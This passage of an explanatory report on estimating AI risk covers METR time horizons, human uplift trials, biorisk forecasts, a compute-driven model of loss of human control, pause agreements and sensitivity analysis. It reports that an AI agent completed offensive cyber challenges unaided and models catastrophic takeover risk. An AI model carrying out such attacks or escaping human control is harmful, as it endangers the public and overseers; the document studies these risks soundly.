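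Opus 4.6's estimated horizon drops when only private tasks are counted because this leaves out five public machine learning research tasks on which it did very well. Those tasks provide much of the evidence for its long horizon. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The human times contain plenty of error too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. METR adjusts for this, but can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

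Most of METR's alternatives lower the 50% time horizon of the strongest models, but stay within the published confidence intervals. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), instead raises time horizons by 28% to 47% by accounting for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's averages ignore. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

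But the same reanalysis found that the doubling time, which is how long the frontier time horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. Forecasters can therefore be more confident about how fast capability is growing than developers can be about whether one model is safe to release. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could still distort the trend.

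The invented loss figures above also relied on the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon adds the same proportion of risk. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. So going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A risk model that uses the logarithm of the time horizon to measure skill would overstate the first gain relative to the second.

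### When an AI reaches the top of the scale

A saturated benchmark gives only a lower bound on capability. If two models both solve all 40 Cybench tasks, one may still be far better at harder tasks. They may also differ on tasks of the same kind. If we treat the 40 tasks as independent draws from a larger pool, a model with a true success rate of 93% would get a perfect score about one time in 18. An attack with ten steps succeeds 48% of the time if each step succeeds 93% of the time, compared with 99% if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time. Two models with perfect scores could therefore differ twofold in how often their attacks succeed.

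METR's task suite ran short of long tasks in early 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) introduced the suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder noted, and none takes more than 30. By February, METR (2026) had called the suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report, and it now marks all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The upper limit of 11,400 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than five years of full-time work, comes from extending a curve far beyond the longest task anyone gave the model.

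For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". This lower bound is enough if the estimated risk is already intolerable at 16 hours, because the developer then doesn't need the exact figure. If the risk is tolerable at 16 hours, the test result can't show that the model is safe, and entering 16 as a best guess would bias the estimate downwards. A distribution that starts at 16 hours and extends upwards would be better, with its shape taken from the trend or from harder tests. An analyst should disclose how they chose the shape, since the data barely constrain it.

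Adding harder tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Very high reliability is harder to measure. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty, because even a perfect AI would score only 98% on a benchmark with 2% broken tasks.

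METR published a new suite of tasks in November 2026, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. The suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who didn't consider any of them useful. A model at the ceiling of an automatically scored test may therefore have plenty of room to improve at work that needs judgement, so saturation on one benchmark is a poor reason to set every factor in a risk estimate to its highest level.

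The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He bases this on data about internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. On his reading, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. His comparison is a useful warning against treating benchmark hours as hours of real work. It is less informative about attacks, since a criminal can often try many targets and needs only a few successes.

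### From test scores to human uplift

Most risk models need an estimate of uplift, and the UK AI Security Institute commissioned a randomised trial to measure it for people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research organisation RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half worked without AI, and the other half had access to models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both groups tried to complete three attack chains, covering network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

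RAND generally found no statistically significant uplift in completing a whole attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, so AI may have helped them mainly by getting them started. Half of the AI users had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups.

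These results are weak evidence that uplift was small. If all 157 people had attempted the same chain and about half had succeeded, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 16 percentage points, and larger for novices alone. On the harder chains almost nobody succeeded with or without AI, so the trial could only detect an improvement large enough to make the attack feasible for some of them. An analyst also can't put the 18 points directly into a risk model, because an increase of that size nearly triples a completion rate of 10% but raises a rate of 60% by less than a third.

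The results also became outdated quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person intervened only when processes stalled. Participants in the trial had a chatbot and up to eight hours, and almost never solved the harder challenges.

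Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete these attacks. They didn't run a second trial with novices, but the inference is plausible because the agent left so little for a person to do. A chatbot user is limited by their own skill, so even a model with a high benchmark score may provide little uplift. An agent's score is a better guide to what an unskilled attacker could achieve. Whether the attacks would cause real damage remains uncertain, because the challenges had no defenders to notice and respond, and real defenders may also benefit from AI.

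### Forecasts that assume a capability

Researchers can't run a trial of an epidemic, so they have asked experts how likely one would be if AI reached a certain capability. This avoids predicting when the capability will arrive. The largest such study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it is that people will cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The answers are opinions that nobody has checked against outcomes.

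| What the experts assumed | Median probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* combine protections against misuse of the AI models with a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these would remove about 90% of the added risk. The study's 0.3% baseline already includes whatever help the experts expected AI to give by 2028, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is not the uplift compared with a world without AI.

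Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so on the same test by April 2025, within months of the survey. To be consistent, an expert who forecast 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the virologists could have given that condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. After learning that AI had matched the virologists, this expert should have raised the overall forecast to 1.5%. The 0.3% and 1.5% are published medians, so they may not come from the same person.

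A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't do this. Months after o3's result, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 people how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, even though the event was slightly broader. The panels were different, and some members may not have known about o3. The experts in the first study may also have taken the assumption that an AI matched top virologists so early as a sign that AI in general was advancing faster than expected. A conditional forecast combines that inference with the direct effect of the capability, so the 1.5% can't be attributed to the capability alone.

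The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of a laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in making a virus. The forecasters expected 12% of those with only the internet to complete all three, and 27% of those who also had mid-2025 AI models. In fact, 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five people) and 5.2% of the AI group (about four) did so. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the rate. Virologists overestimated the most, and generalists with strong forecasting records came closest.

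After the forecasters saw these results, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That change was far smaller than their disagreement in the first round, when a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The range narrowed noticeably in the second round, but by then the forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

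Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters about hypothetical trial results. The median outbreak risk would be 0.3% if 5% of participants completed the tasks, 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the others did, and 1.3% if half of participants did. So the forecasters expected a fivefold rise in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, and a tenfold rise to roughly quadruple it. An analyst could use these answers to convert a range of possible trial results into a range of risks, instead of relying on a single assumed capability. The forecasters expected the AI group's success rate to reach only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% by 2030.

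## How assumed growth in compute changes the estimate

The forecasts above assume that AI reaches a certain capability, without estimating when. Other projections start with compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. Analysts can count chips and forecast how many more companies will buy, but they need three assumptions to get from there to a probability of harm: how much useful work the hardware does, how much capability that work produces, and how much danger the capability brings.

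### From training runs to effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a weak guide to capability because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this. If better methods reach a given capability with a third of the operations, each operation under the new methods counts as three under the old ones.

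Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, and the gap widens quickly as the gains compound. The last column below assumes that physical compute also quadruples every year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over two years | Growth in effective compute over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 144-fold |
| 16-fold | 256-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 60-fold | 3,600-fold | 57,600-fold |

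A forecaster who assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 16-fold a year instead of 3-fold will project 28 times as much effective compute after two years from the same chips. A projection that gives only the hardware forecast therefore leaves out a large and very uncertain factor. Legal thresholds defined by training compute have the same problem, since a model below the threshold today may be as capable as one that was above it two years ago.

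Training compute also doesn't measure what a model gains after training. Inference compute is what a model uses when it runs, and users can increase it by letting the model reason for longer or try again. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in 10% of attempts (an invented figure). If the attempts are independent, the same model, with no extra training compute, will find at least one exploit about 65% of the time in 10 attempts and about 96% of the time in 30. The attacker has to recognise a success, but that is often easy because an exploit either works or doesn't. Anyone reporting a risk estimate should therefore state how much inference compute they assume attackers can afford, especially if the capability tests used less.

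### One model of the whole chain

In two papers from November 2026, the economist Li Gan models how compute growth affects the probability of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model to work out how long two rival countries could sustain an agreement to pause. In both papers, catastrophe essentially means a loss of human control over AI.

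The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Compute *K* doubles every six months, and the lab spends a share *x* of it on capability research. Capability then grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *θ* exp(*ρF*) (*xK*)ᵋ

The constant *θ* sets the overall speed. Gan sets *ε* to ½, so four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. The term exp(*ρF*) represents AI helping to build its successors, and Gan chooses *ρ* so that, for the same compute, research runs ten times as fast at the end as at the start.

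The hazard rate *λ* is the probability of a catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. (It is a rate, so it can exceed 1.)

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] exp(−*S*)

Here *h* is "state hazard", the danger of each month spent operating a model of a given capability. The second term is "step hazard", the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves both hazards.

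Gan chooses *h* and *k* so that a lab developing at full speed faces a hazard of *b* exp(*κF*) per unit of capability gained. With *κ* at about 2.2, the last bit of progress is nine times as dangerous as the first.

At full speed, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 over 18 months, an increase of about 255-fold. Compute grows eightfold in that time but contributes only a factor of 2.8, because it enters the calculation as a square root. AI's help with research contributes a factor of 10, and the assumed shape of the hazard contributes a factor of 9. Most of the increase therefore comes from these two other assumptions rather than from compute growth.

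### What a 75% risk means in hazard terms

Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*H*)

In Gan's full-speed scenario *P* is 75%, so *H* is 1.386. Halving *H* gives a probability of 50%, and doubling it gives about 94%. Nobody knows the hazard of future AI to within a factor of two, so on this model an estimate of 75% should come with a range of at least 50% to 94%.

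Errors on the high side also look smaller than they are when expressed as probabilities. A rise from 75% to 94% is only 19 points, but it cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe from one in four to one in 16. At the low end, the probability moves almost in proportion to the hazard, so a 5% risk becomes about 2.5% if the hazard halves and about 10% if it doubles.

A single figure also doesn't show when the danger occurs. The full-speed lab passes the halfway point in capability after about 15 months, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months. Because the hazard changes over time, a limit on monthly risk is hard to translate into a total. The limit in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. If the hazard stayed at the limit for the longest period the regulator allows (30 months), the total risk would be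 77%, slightly above the full-speed figure. But one policy Gan simulates stays within the limit and has a total risk of 8%, because its hazard is far below the limit until near the end.

### Borrowed, assumed and fitted numbers

The 75% is an input that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress. Gan then adjusts the model until it reproduces that figure.

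| Source of the number | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Borrowed from the AI Futures Project | 18 months of takeoff at full speed; 75% risk at full speed; about 40% risk under a "safety-case regime"; about 12 months for a rival to catch up if the leader stops |
| Assumed by Gan | Compute doubles every six months; research speed rises with the square root of compute; research becomes ten times as fast through AI's help; three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range; half of it is state hazard |
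| Fitted to the borrowed numbers | Speed of research, to give 18 months; scale of the hazard, to give 75%; effect of safety research, to give 40% |

The last fitted number has the least evidence behind it. In a safety-case regime, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan represents this with a quite different policy, a 12-month pause at the start during which safety research continues at its usual level and compute does not grow. For the pause to reduce the risk to 40%, each month of safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve such months reduce the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, the pause itself adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40% risk.

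The 8.3% is the figure that makes a pause match someone else's judgement about a different policy, and it doesn't come from any study of safety research. Gan calls the mapping a modelling assumption, and it affects every later result about the value of time for safety research.

Other forecasters put the overall risk far below 75%. Gan mentions a group that gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they can't directly replace the 75%, but they show how unusual that starting figure is.

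### Does compute itself raise the risk?

*K* doesn't appear in the hazard equation. A lab that runs ten times as many copies of the same AI model has the same hazard, because Gan treats inference compute only as a service to customers. Gan's model therefore can't represent the danger of more AI agents, or of agents with more time to reason. Compute affects the hazard only through the speed of development.

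Speed works in two directions. A faster lab spends fewer months at each level of capability, which reduces state hazard. But it also reaches each level with less safety knowledge. The table works through three growth rates with Gan's equations and leaves the other parameters unchanged. (Gan doesn't report this calculation.)

| Compute doubles every | Length of takeoff | Risk if safety research works as fitted | Risk if safety research has no effect |
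|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no growth) | 32 months | 63% | 91% |
| 6 months | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 3 months | 13 months | 79% | 68% |

The last column rescales the hazard so that the middle row stays at 75%, as Gan does in several comparisons. An analyst can't tell from the compute forecast alone whether faster growth raises or lowers the risk, because the direction depends on whether safety research works. If it works, faster growth in compute raises the risk by leaving less time for research. Faster growth lowers the risk if safety research is useless, since extra months would only add exposure.

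The third column also depends on the model's assumption that capability research speeds up when total compute grows, while safety research responds only to its share of compute. Under this assumption, a lab that keeps 5% of its compute for safety does safety research no faster after that 5% has grown eightfold. Gan also tests a version in which safety research benefits from the amount of compute, and pacing rules then reduce risk much more. For example, a monthly risk limit cuts the probability of catastrophe by 74 percentage points instead of 10.5. The limit is reset in each version so that it delays development by at most a year.

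Compute that accumulates during a pause has a similarly mixed effect. If safety research is useless, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk in the model by 4.7 points, despite the extra year of exposure. This is because early models are not very dangerous, and the lab resumes with more compute and passes through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that a rapid step is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. Gan acknowledges that catching up after a pause could increase the risk if speed itself adds danger.

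Growing compute also makes a pause between rival countries harder to sustain. In Gan's second paper, a leader and a follower agree to pause, and the follower could cheat by resuming in secret. Neither country's AI improves while both comply, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, one that starts after a year needs 8.6, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond as the pause goes on, so the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive. In Gan's main example, neither country would find the agreement worth its cost after month 18.9. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, that point comes at month 10.9.

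The dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date from month 18.9 to month 31.8, a larger change than doubling the growth rate of compute produces.

### How far other assumptions move the results

In Gan's first paper, the main threshold is that no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fit. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the monthly limit. Getting below the limit takes ln 57 ≈ 4.05 units of safety knowledge. A lab that put all its compute into safety research would gain at most 0.236 units a month at the fitted productivity, so it would need at least 17.2 months. The regulator allows 30 months in total (18 at full speed and 12 of delay), which gives the threshold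 of 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57.

This is only a minimum, because the lab also has to develop the AI. Gan shows that one policy succeeds if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Under this policy, the lab spends a year entirely on safety research and then follows the normal development path, still using all its spare compute for safety research. This is the policy with the 8% risk mentioned above, at the lowest productivity for which it works.

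Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and the thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69. They don't change because he lowers the monthly limit in proportion to the hazard each time, from 0.0492 to 0.0018 in the 5% case, which keeps the ratio between the two constant. The reruns confirm the algebra, but they give a regulator no information about a fixed limit, such as 1% a month, when the true risk is unknown.

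If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the two thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers lose 43% of the value of AI services over five years under the safety-first policy, up from 13%. Gan describes 36 months as a slow case, but the forecasts he cites for the same period have 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years, so those forecasters consider even slower takeoffs plausible.

The monthly limit's effect on risk can also reverse depending on what the analyst holds fixed. Suppose safety research is half as productive as in Gan's fit. If the underlying dangers stay the same, full-speed risk rises to 93.5%, and the limit lowers it to 88.1%. If the analyst instead keeps full-speed risk at 75% and rescales the dangers to match, the limit raises risk to 81.6%, because the lab faces a lower hazard for much longer. Both are legitimate ways to vary one input, but a reader who sees only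 one could be misled about whether the policy helps.

The estimate changes even more with the assumption about when the danger ends. Gan's baseline for two countries assumes that once one completes the takeoff, the other's AI stops being a threat, perhaps because the winner intervenes. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe. If the danger lasts until the second country also completes its takeoff, the same pause leaves a 79% risk. Both figures use the same compute forecast. Anyone quoting the 7% should say in the same sentence that it assumes the threat from the second country ends when the first one finishes.

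### Effective Compute-at-Risk

Compute can also enter a risk measure without any estimate of probability. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) for models that AI companies use internally. He models it on banks' risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. The formula is

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* is its autonomy score, and *R* is its reach score, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect if it were misaligned. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the sector. A higher ECAR triggers stronger controls, such as independent audits or restrictions on network access.

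Mehta's worked example is a hypothetical research agent with 3 × 10²⁶ operations of effective training compute, an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying these gives a central estimate of 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the illustrative cut-off of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. Because the company has disclosed little about the agent's tools, an assessor would use the upper ends of the ranges for autonomy (0.85) and reach (0.25), which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the cut-off. Using the upper ends when disclosure is limited gives companies a reason to disclose more.

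ECAR is measured in weighted operations and includes neither probability nor damage in deaths or dollars, so it doesn't measure expected loss. Mehta describes it as a proxy for how far the effects of a misaligned model could spread, which makes it closer to a hazard in Kaplan and Garrick's sense than to a risk. Because its scores are relative, ECAR doesn't rise and fall with the potential loss, as a useful proxy would.

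If another company releases a model with twice the reach of the previous leader, the research agent's reach score halves and its cautious ECAR drops from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵. The agent leaves the strictest tier, although neither it nor the harm it could do has changed. If every model in the sector doubled its reach, no score would change, though losses could be much larger. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the frontier. That makes sense for deciding which companies deserve the most scrutiny this year, but a regulator who wants to know whether total exposure is growing needs fixed units, such as the number of connected systems.

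Multiplication also causes a problem when reach is very low. A very capable model in a sealed environment has an ECAR near zero because its reach is near zero, even though one configuration change or a theft could expand that reach overnight. Mehta adds a minimum reach score for highly capable models and has assessors recalculate whenever deployment changes. These corrections are sensible, though someone has to choose the minimum as an additional input.

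The formula also makes ECAR proportional to compute, so a model with twice the effective compute counts as twice as much exposure. In Gan's model, by contrast, compute has a weaker effect on the speed of research, and danger grows exponentially with capability. No evidence yet settles which is closer to the truth. Mehta's example gives ranges for autonomy and reach but only a single value for effective compute. Compute may well be the least certain of the three, since two efficiency estimates differ 28-fold after only two years.

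### The objection that the precision is false

Gan and Mehta both turn rough judgements into precise numbers, which decision-makers may trust too much. Mehta raises this objection to his own proposal. His metrics are estimates built on other estimates, and bank regulation relies on conditions that AI lacks, such as auditable balance sheets and markets that constantly reprice risk. Borrowing bank regulation's ratios and tiers might give false assurance.

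He replies that he is borrowing the function of bank regulation, not its exact form, and that regulators should use pilot exercises to calibrate, and possibly refute, the metrics. But the exercises he describes would show whether the response system works, by measuring things like how quickly a report reaches the right people and how long an intruder goes unnoticed. Testing whether a higher ECAR goes with greater harm would require comparing scores with the severity of actual incidents.

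Gan replies that the magnitudes in his scenario are "judgments, not estimates", and that his analytical results don't depend on them. This is a good defence of the general finding that a regulator can't promise both low risk and a short delay without some minimum confidence in safety research, since that finding holds for a wide range of numbers. The reply is a weaker defence of the 8% and 75% in the paper's abstract, where a hurried reader will see them first.

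The analytical results also depend on the form of the equations. The success of the safety-first policy, for instance, depends on knowledge from early models continuing to protect later ones. When Gan assumes that half of that knowledge loses its value over the takeoff, the productivity the policy needs rises from 0.69 to 1.07 times the fitted value. He concludes that the most useful things to measure are how much safety research reduces hazard and how well the knowledge carries over to stronger models. Nobody has measured either in units of hazard.

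## Measuring which assumptions drive the result

Gan found the assumptions that mattered most by changing them and rerunning his model. Sensitivity analysis does this systematically, but its measures use different definitions of influence, so two analysts can rank the same assumptions differently without either making a mistake. The measures are easy to compare on the invented estimate of $20 million a year because it has only four inputs.

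### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to move one input to each end of its plausible range while holding the others at their central values, then repeat this for each of the other inputs. The ranges below are invented.

| Input | Central value | Range | Expected yearly loss across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 50 to 200 | $10 million to $40 million |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 8 to 12 | $16 million to $24 million |
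| Success rate | 2% | 1% to 6% | $10 million to $60 million |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $0.5 million to $5 million | $10 million to $100 million |

Changing one input at a time gives a useful first ranking, with damage mattering most and attempts least, but it can mislead readers about how high losses could go. No single change takes the estimate above $100 million. The expected loss is $720 million with all four inputs at their high ends and $2 million with all four at their low ends.

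The four separate increases add up to $144 million, so adding them to the original $20 million gives only $164 million. The remaining $556 million of the worst case comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. Raising the success rate from 2% to 6% adds $40 million if each success costs $1 million, but $200 million if each costs $5 million. One-at-a-time analysis misses this because it only tests the success rate with damage at its central value.

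If a model only multiplies its inputs, an analyst can find the combined effect by multiplying the separate ratios (2 × 1.2 × 3 × 5 = 36, and 36 × $20 million = $720 million). This doesn't work if the model has a threshold or alternative routes to success. If the inputs are independent and each has a 5% chance of being at its high end, the chance that all four are is only 1 in 160,000. But a more capable AI could raise several of them together, so the combined case is still worth calculating.

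The Morris method repeats the one-at-a-time test from many random starting points. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) explains the procedure. The analyst records each input's average effect and how much that effect varies. In the invented example, an extra percentage point of success adds $2 million when the other inputs are at their low ends and $120 million when they are at their high ends. A spread this wide suggests interactions, although a curved response to a single input can also produce one. The method needs few model runs. In Francom and Nachtsheim's test on a ten-input model of how materials deform, 44 runs were enough to identify the most important input.

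### Dividing an increase among the factors

Now suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, the success rate by 3 and the damage by 1.2, and leaves the number of attempts unchanged. The expected loss rises 5.4-fold, from $20 million to $108 million. The extra attackers account for $10 million of the increase if we change their number first, but $36 million if we change it last.

Shapley values remove this dependence on order by averaging over every possible order. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses them to divide the rise in risk among the risk factors, and works with the logarithm of total risk. The Shapley value of factor *i* is

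*φ*ᵢ = average over all orders of [*f*(*Z* with *i* added) − *f*(*Z*)]

Here *Z* is the set of factors that already have their AI values when factor *i*'s turn comes, and *f*(*Z*) is the logarithm of total risk at that point. Let *U* be a factor's average value with AI and *B* its average baseline value. Then

*f*(*Z*) = ln(product of *U* for the factors in *Z* × product of *B* for the rest)

Changing factor *i* replaces *B*ᵢ with *U*ᵢ and leaves every other term alone. The other terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

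*φ*ᵢ = ln *U*ᵢ − ln *B*ᵢ = ln(*U*ᵢ / *B*ᵢ)

With logarithms, each factor's share is the same whatever order the factors are changed in, so no averaging is needed. In the example, the logarithms are 0.405 for attackers, 1.099 for success and 0.182 for damage, and they add up to 1.686, the logarithm of 5.4. Attackers account for about 24% of the increase, success for 65% and damage for 11%. Attempts account for none of it because they didn't change, and ln 1 is zero. Averaging the dollar increases over all orders gives 25%, 63% and 12%, so using logarithms makes little difference here.

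The shares don't show how much total risk increased. A 2% rise could produce the same shares as a 5.4-fold rise. SaferAI also gives negative shares to factors that fall, and scales the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%. If AI doubled the number of attackers and halved their success rate, the shares would be +50% and −50%, even though total risk hadn't changed. A table of shares is therefore hard to interpret without the change in total risk next to it.

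### No dominant factor in SaferAI's scenarios

SaferAI calculated these shares for all nine of its attack scenarios and found no factor that clearly drives risk across them. A factor that was crucial in one scenario could be unimportant in another, or even reduce the risk. The number of attempts per attacker never had the largest share. The simulated experts' reasons for this included the greater danger of being caught by the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

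In the scenario where small groups steal data with purchased passwords, AI at the state-of-the-art setting greatly increased the number of attacks but didn't improve their chance of success. In most other scenarios, it did improve the chance of success. A developer who studied only the data theft scenario might focus on safeguards that limit how many people can use the model, and neglect the help it gives each user.

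SaferAI also divided the change in the success rate among the steps of an attack. Five types of step had the most influence: getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher access rights, spreading through the network, and causing the final damage. But their influence varied between scenarios. Getting in, for example, was among the most important steps in many scenarios but had a negative share of the change in others.

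Some of this inconsistency probably comes from the simulated experts' narrow ranges. In the earlier example, such a range lowered a factor's average from 23.5 to 12.3. Its Shapley value would be ln(12.3/23.5), or about −0.65, even though the simulated expert believed AI helped. SaferAI links the negative shares in four scenarios to this effect and to the expected friction from using AI. Such errors could hide a dominant factor, so the finding is weak evidence that there isn't one.

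### Shares of the variance

SaferAI's Shapley values divide up the rise in risk that AI brings. They don't show which inputs make the estimate uncertain, since a factor can account for most of the rise and still be well measured. To divide up the uncertainty, analysts most often use Sobol indices, which are shares of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The first-order index of an input *X*ᵢ is

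*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

*Y* is the result, and E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ] is its average when *X*ᵢ is fixed and everything else varies. For damage, the analyst would fix the damage per success at many values in turn, record the average loss for each, and calculate how much those averages vary. The total index also includes interactions:

*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

*X*₋ᵢ stands for all inputs except *X*ᵢ. The total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew all the other inputs.

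We calculate the indices for the invented example by treating each range in the first table as the 90% range of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with independent inputs. The median loss rises from $20 million to $38 million because the ranges for success and damage extend further upwards than downwards. The 90% range for the loss is $7 million to $193 million.

| Input | First-order index | Total index | First-order index for the logarithm of the loss |
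|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 12% | 26% | 18% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Success rate | 21% | 41% | 30% |
| Damage per success | 38% | 62% | 50% |

The first-order indices add up to about 71%, so interactions account for the other 29% of the variance. The total indices add up to more than 100% because they count each interaction once for every input involved. Calculating these indices can take a very large number of model runs, so analysts with slow models often fit a fast approximation to a few runs and calculate the indices from that. In Francom and Nachtsheim's test, an approximation based on 1,000 runs produced indices that matched those from two million runs.

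The ranking also depends on the ranges the analyst chose. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, cite earlier work in which different input distributions changed the order of the indices. If the analyst in the example lowered the top of the damage range from $5 million to $2 million, damage would drop from first place to a tie for second with attackers. An analyst who is overconfident about an input will therefore give it too low an index, and may then decide it needs no further research.

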